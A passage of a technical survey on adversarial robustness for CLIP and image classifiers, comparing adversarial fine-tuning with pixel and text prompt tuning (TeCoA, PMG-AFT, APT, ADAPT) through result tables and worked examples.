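| Two tokens in each of nine image-encoder layers | 13,824 |
| Sixteen learned vectors in the text prompt | 8,192 |

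A text prompt changes only the sentence vectors, which act as CLIP's head. It can move the boundaries between classes, but it doesn't undo the attack's changes to the image's features.

### Why clean accuracy falls

Suppose an image has one strong pixel, with a value of +1 or −1, that matches the label 90% of the time. It also has 100 faint pixels. Each averages 0.05 in the direction of the label, with independent noise that has a standard deviation of 0.2. Averaging the faint pixels reduces the standard deviation to 0.02, so a classifier that uses their average is right 99.4% of the time.

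An attacker who may change each pixel by 0.1 can push all the faint pixels the wrong way. Their average becomes −0.05, and the classifier is right 0.6% of the time. The same attack can't flip the strong pixel, so a classifier that uses only that pixel stays at 90% accuracy. Adversarial training favours the strong pixel, which raises accuracy under attack by 89 points and lowers it on clean images by 9 points.

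*Exploring Visual Prompting* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) cites a similar argument, that robust classifiers learn fundamentally different features from ordinary ones. It also cites researchers who think the trade-off is avoidable, so the example explains how clean accuracy can fall but doesn't prove that it must.

### Fine-tuning CLIP against training a prompt

Mao, Geng and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness for Large-Scale Models*, asked whether CLIP could learn to resist attacks on one dataset and stay robust on others. Their loss, known as TeCoA, compares the attacked image with the class sentences:

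$$L = -\log \frac{\exp(\cos(f(x+\delta),\, t_y)/\tau)}{\sum_c \exp(\cos(f(x+\delta),\, t_c)/\tau)},$$

where $f$ is the image encoder, $t_c$ is the sentence vector for class $c$, and $y$ is the correct class. The text encoder stays frozen. Fine-tuning did better than prompts with this loss, while prompts did better when the loss did not use text. One plausible reason is that fine-tuning without text lets the image vectors drift away from the sentences that CLIP needs on a new dataset, and a frozen encoder limits the drift.

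Mao, Geng and colleagues report an average gain in robust accuracy of over 31 points on ImageNet and 15 other datasets. Wang and colleagues later compared both approaches after training on TinyImageNet and found much smaller gains. Their prompts combined a pattern over the whole image with extra tokens. The table shows averages under attacks of 1/255 over TinyImageNet and 15 datasets that the models had not trained on.

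| CLIP ViT-B/32 | Clean | PGD, 10 steps | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 60.0% | 17.4% | 1.7% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 54.8% | 13.8% | |
| Fine-tuning with TeCoA | 47.0% | 27.0% | 10.3% |
| Prompts with TeCoA | 28.5% | 18.3% | |
| Fine-tuning guided by the original CLIP | 55.7% | 32.0% | 17.9% |
| Prompts guided by the original CLIP | 36.0% | 22.7% | |

Without further training, CLIP fails almost completely under AutoAttack. Fine-tuning with TeCoA recovers some accuracy under attack but lowers accuracy on clean images by 13 points. Ordinary fine-tuning on the same data lowers clean accuracy by about 5 points, so the attacks used in training don't explain the whole loss.

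The prompts halve clean accuracy, and their robust accuracy under PGD averages 18.2% on the 15 unseen datasets, compared with 18.5% for unmodified CLIP. This PGD attack was weak, though, as shown by the drop from 17.4% to 1.7% under AutoAttack. The prompts might keep more of their accuracy than unmodified CLIP under a stronger attack, but Wang and colleagues report AutoAttack results only for the fine-tuned models.

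Their own method, PMG-AFT, keeps the new model close to the original. It adds one penalty when the model's predictions on an attacked image differ from the original CLIP's, and another when its predictions differ between the clean and attacked versions. The first penalty raised clean accuracy from 47.0% to 58.3% but robust accuracy by only 1.5 points. Adding the second raised robust accuracy to 32.0% but lowered clean accuracy by 2.6 points. Each pass through the data took 849 seconds, more than 1.5 times as long as with TeCoA.

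### One pixel prompt for each class

A pixel prompt shared by all classes may be too limited to protect each one. *Visual Prompting for Adversarial Robustness* (Chen, Lorenz and colleagues, 2022) therefore trained a separate prompt for each of CIFAR-10's ten classes. It started with an ordinary ResNet-18 that scored 94.92% on clean images and trained the prompts on ten-step PGD attacks of size 8/255.

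At test time, nobody knows which class's prompt to use. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Phase and Amplitude-aware Prompting* (2025) solves this by trying every prompt and combining the results into one prediction. This takes ten forward passes on CIFAR-10 and would take a thousand on ImageNet.

Unlike a shared prompt, a class-wise prompt trained only on dogs can lower its loss by making the network answer "dog" whatever the picture shows. Trying all ten prompts on a picture would then produce ten confident, contradictory answers. Chen, Lorenz and colleagues compare this to a backdoor, a hidden trigger that forces a chosen prediction, and add a penalty to discourage it. Their prompts were more robust than a single shared prompt, but clean accuracy dropped noticeably and the method still trailed test-time defences.

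### Learned words on a robust encoder

*One Prompt Word is Enough to Boost Adversarial Robustness* (Li, Guan and colleagues, 2024) trains the text prompt instead. Its method, adversarial prompt tuning (APT), uses the min-max objective above but trains only the prompt's vectors. With attacks of size 4/255, adding a single learned word raised average accuracy by 13 points and robust accuracy by 8.5 points over hand-written prompts.

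These gains are impressive for one word, but text prompts are not a substitute for adversarial fine-tuning. The standard benchmark for this method adds the prompt to a CLIP encoder already fine-tuned with TeCoA, so the compute-intensive training is done beforehand and the prompt adapts the resulting encoder to a new dataset.

### Inheriting robustness from the source model

A pixel prompt can also gain robustness from a classifier that someone else has adversarially trained. Li and colleagues took ImageNet classifiers from RobustBench, a public collection of robust models, and trained pixel prompts on them for new tasks without using attacks. These prompts kept a good part of the original classifiers' robustness, while prompts trained on ordinary classifiers had no meaningful robustness.

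The researchers report the share of initially correct answers that survive an attack. Like relative robustness, this measure can flatter a poor model. Multiplying it by clean accuracy gives the share of all images that the model still gets right. For ResNet-50, with the mapping between old and new classes updated during training, the results are:

| New task | Clean, ordinary source | Clean, robust source | Under attack, robust source |
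|---|---|---|---|
| Flowers102 | 26.2% | 17.7% | 6.1% |
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 53.9% | 17.6% | 13.1% |
| CIFAR-100 | 38.9% | 11.5% | 7.0% |

On traffic signs, three-quarters of the model's correct answers stay correct under attack, but it gave few correct answers even without the attack. The attack was the one-step fast gradient sign method, so the true robust accuracy may be lower. With a small vision transformer, choosing a robust source model reduced clean accuracy on Flowers102 from 77.5% to 14.3%. Elsayed and colleagues' adversarially trained Inception network lost no accuracy when they reprogrammed it for handwritten digits, so the loss evidently depends on the task.

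The learned prompts also look different, resembling noise on ordinary models but containing recognisable shapes and textures on robust ones. Training builds a pixel prompt from the model's input gradients, so this difference fits earlier findings that the input gradients of robust networks follow features people can see.

Li and colleagues then tried to recover clean accuracy by grouping the source model's outputs. They matched each new class to a group of ImageNet classes instead of a single one, and used the highest score in the group as the score for the new class. They compared this with adversarial training of the prompt. The table gives clean accuracy first, then the share of all images classified correctly under attack, calculated as before.

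| Robust ResNet-50 | Plain prompt | Adversarially trained prompt | Grouped outputs | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flowers102 | 17.7%, 6.1% | 16.2%, 8.6% | 22.5%, 7.8% | 19.2%, 10.1% |
| DTD (textures) | 18.4%, 7.9% | 17.6%, 9.1% | 20.5%, 10.4% | 19.3%, 9.9% |
| OxfordPets | 27.2%, 10.5% | 24.8%, 9.2% | 33.7%, 12.9% | 31.5%, 12.0% |

Adversarial training took about six times as long as training a plain prompt, and on the pets dataset it lowered accuracy both under attack and on clean images. Grouping the outputs takes almost no extra computation and did better on two of the three datasets. Even so, the best robust accuracy in the table is 12.9%, which would be of little use in practice.

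### Overfitting to the classes seen in training

CLIP can classify things it was never trained to name, but Chen, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) found in *Learning What Not to Learn* that training a prompt to resist attacks often makes CLIP more vulnerable on classes left out of that training. They split each of 11 datasets into two sets of classes, trained on 16 images from each class in one set, and tested on both with 100-step PGD attacks of 4/255. As training went on, the loss on attacked images stayed stable for the seen classes but rose for the unseen ones.

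In the table, "decoys" is the remedy described below, and FAP is an earlier method that trains prompts in both of CLIP's encoders. Each cell lists clean accuracy, then robust accuracy.

| CLIP ViT-B/32, fine-tuned with TeCoA | Seen classes | Unseen classes |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-written prompt | 44.5%, 14.6% | 42.2%, 16.1% |
| Text prompt (APT) | 58.6%, 27.4% | 30.1%, 11.0% |
| Text prompt with decoys | 60.0%, 27.5% | 39.0%, 15.7% |
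| Prompts in both encoders (FAP) | 58.0%, 28.0% | 39.8%, 16.2% |
| Prompts in both encoders with decoys | 56.8%, 28.5% | 41.4%, 17.8% |

APT nearly doubles robust accuracy on the seen classes, but on unseen classes it is worse than the hand-written prompt it replaced. On satellite images, robust accuracy on unseen classes fell from 22.4% to 5.3%. The same thing happened with a larger CLIP model and with encoders trained in other ways.

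Chen and colleagues attribute the problem to shortcuts, which they illustrate with two features. The first carries the meaning, and the second is a shortcut that happens to separate positive and negative examples more widely in the seen classes. Positive examples there centre on $(1.5, 3)$ and negative ones on $(-1.5, -3)$. A classifier with weights $(1, 2)$ gives a positive example at $(1.5, 3)$ a score of $1.5 + 6 = 7.5$. In the unseen classes the shortcut reverses, so a positive example sits at $(1.5, -3)$ and the same classifier wrongly gives it a negative score, $1.5 - 6 = -4.5$. A classifier with weights $(1, 0)$ ignores the shortcut and classifies both examples correctly.

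Their remedy, ADAPT, trains extra "decoy" prompts to pick up the shortcuts. Each decoy learns to classify attacked images while moving away from the hand-written sentence vectors. The main prompt minimises

$$L_{\text{ce}} + \beta\,\|t - t_H\|_1 + \lambda \cos^2(\bar t,\, \bar d),$$

where $L_{\text{ce}}$ is the classification loss on attacked images, $t$ is the prompt's sentence vectors, and $t_H$ is the hand-written ones. $\bar t$ and $\bar d$ are the averages over classes for the main prompt and the decoy. The middle term anchors the prompt to ordinary language, and the last one pushes it to be perpendicular to the decoy. The engineer discards the decoys after training, so they don't slow the model in use. On ImageNet, they raised training time from 5.8 to 9.7 hours and memory from 11.5 to 27.5 GB.

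Much of ADAPT's gain over APT comes from the anchor. Decoys affect the main prompt only through the last term, so removing that term isolates the anchor's effect. On unseen classes, this version scored 37.5% on clean images and 13.2% under attack. The anchor therefore accounts for 7.4 of the 8.9 points that ADAPT gains over APT in clean accuracy, and for 2.2 of the 4.7 points in robust accuracy.

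Chen and colleagues also prove a guarantee. They assume that image features split into a meaningful part and a shortcut part of length at most $B$, and that the hand-written sentences use only the meaningful part. If those sentences classify an image correctly by a margin of $\gamma$, the learned prompt does too whenever

$$\gamma > 2\varepsilon_{\text{sem}} + 2B\,\varepsilon_U.$$

Here $\varepsilon_{\text{sem}}$ is the largest distance between a learned sentence vector and its hand-written counterpart, and $\varepsilon_U$ is the largest shortcut component in a learned vector. Under these assumptions $\varepsilon_U$ can't exceed $\varepsilon_{\text{sem}}$, because the hand-written vectors have no shortcut component. Staying close to the hand-written prompt is therefore enough to satisfy the condition, with or without decoys. It is less clear why the perpendicular term helps as much as it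 does, since it constrains only the average sentence vector, and a component shared by all the classes adds the same amount to every score.

Keeping the adapted model close to the original had helped before. PMG-AFT does this when fine-tuning the model, and *Revisiting the Robust Generalization of Adversarial Prompt Tuning* (2024) does it when training prompts, by keeping the prompted model's predictions consistent with those of the original CLIP.

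Under AutoAttack, the best version of ADAPT reached 13.8% accuracy on unseen classes, compared with 13.2% for the hand-written prompt. Adversarial prompt tuning helps a lot when an engineer knows all the classes in advance, but if users may add classes later, even the improved method offers hardly any more protection than the robust encoder already provides.

### Accuracy on unattacked shifted images

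Training against attacks does not make CLIP handle natural shift better. Chen and colleagues trained prompts on ImageNet and tested them on its variants, including images they had not attacked. The figures below for ordinary CLIP ViT-B/32 come from Wang and colleagues (ImageNet) and Tsai and colleagues (the other two sets).

| Accuracy on unattacked images | ImageNet | ImageNet-Sketch | ImageNet-R |
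|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary CLIP | 62.0% | 39.5% | 67.9% |
| Fine-tuned with TeCoA at 4/255 | 40.1% | 17.6% | 37.5% |
| The same encoder with APT | 41.1% | 18.2% | 37.0% |
| The same encoder with ADAPT | 41.3% | 18.6% | 38.7% |

The fine-tuned encoder keeps 65% of CLIP's accuracy on ImageNet but only 55% on renditions and 45% on sketches. Different sentence templates could account for a few points of the loss, but not 30. Adversarial fine-tuning therefore reduces accuracy more on drawings than on photographs, and tuning a prompt afterwards recovers almost none of the lost accuracy. On ImageNet-A, every version scored about 4%.

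Training against weaker attacks would probably reduce clean accuracy less. The TeCoA encoder trained at 1/255 had a clean accuracy of 54.4% on the seen classes of the 11 datasets, ten points higher than the one trained at 4/255. The training method also matters. In Chen and colleagues' tests without a learned prompt, an encoder from *Robust CLIP* (2024), which fine-tunes without labels, was more accurate than the TeCoA encoder on both clean and attacked images.

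*Double Visual Defense* (2025) attributes the large drop in accuracy on clean images to brief adversarial tuning on ImageNet. It trains CLIP on attacked images from the start of pre-training, and reports much better robustness with CLIP's zero-shot ability intact. If that holds for drawings too, narrow training data may reduce accuracy on them more than robustness itself does. But this approach multiplies the compute needed for pre-training, already the most compute-intensive stage, whereas prompts were meant to reduce the compute needed for robustness.

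Adversarial training could affect accuracy on corrupted images differently from accuracy on drawings. Its effect on corrupted images may be similar to that of training on Gaussian noise, since small changes to individual pixels also disturb fine detail most. In that case, it should help with noise and some kinds of blur but make fog and low contrast harder. Neither Wang and colleagues nor Chen and colleagues tested their models on ImageNet-C, so this is still a prediction for adversarially trained CLIP prompts.
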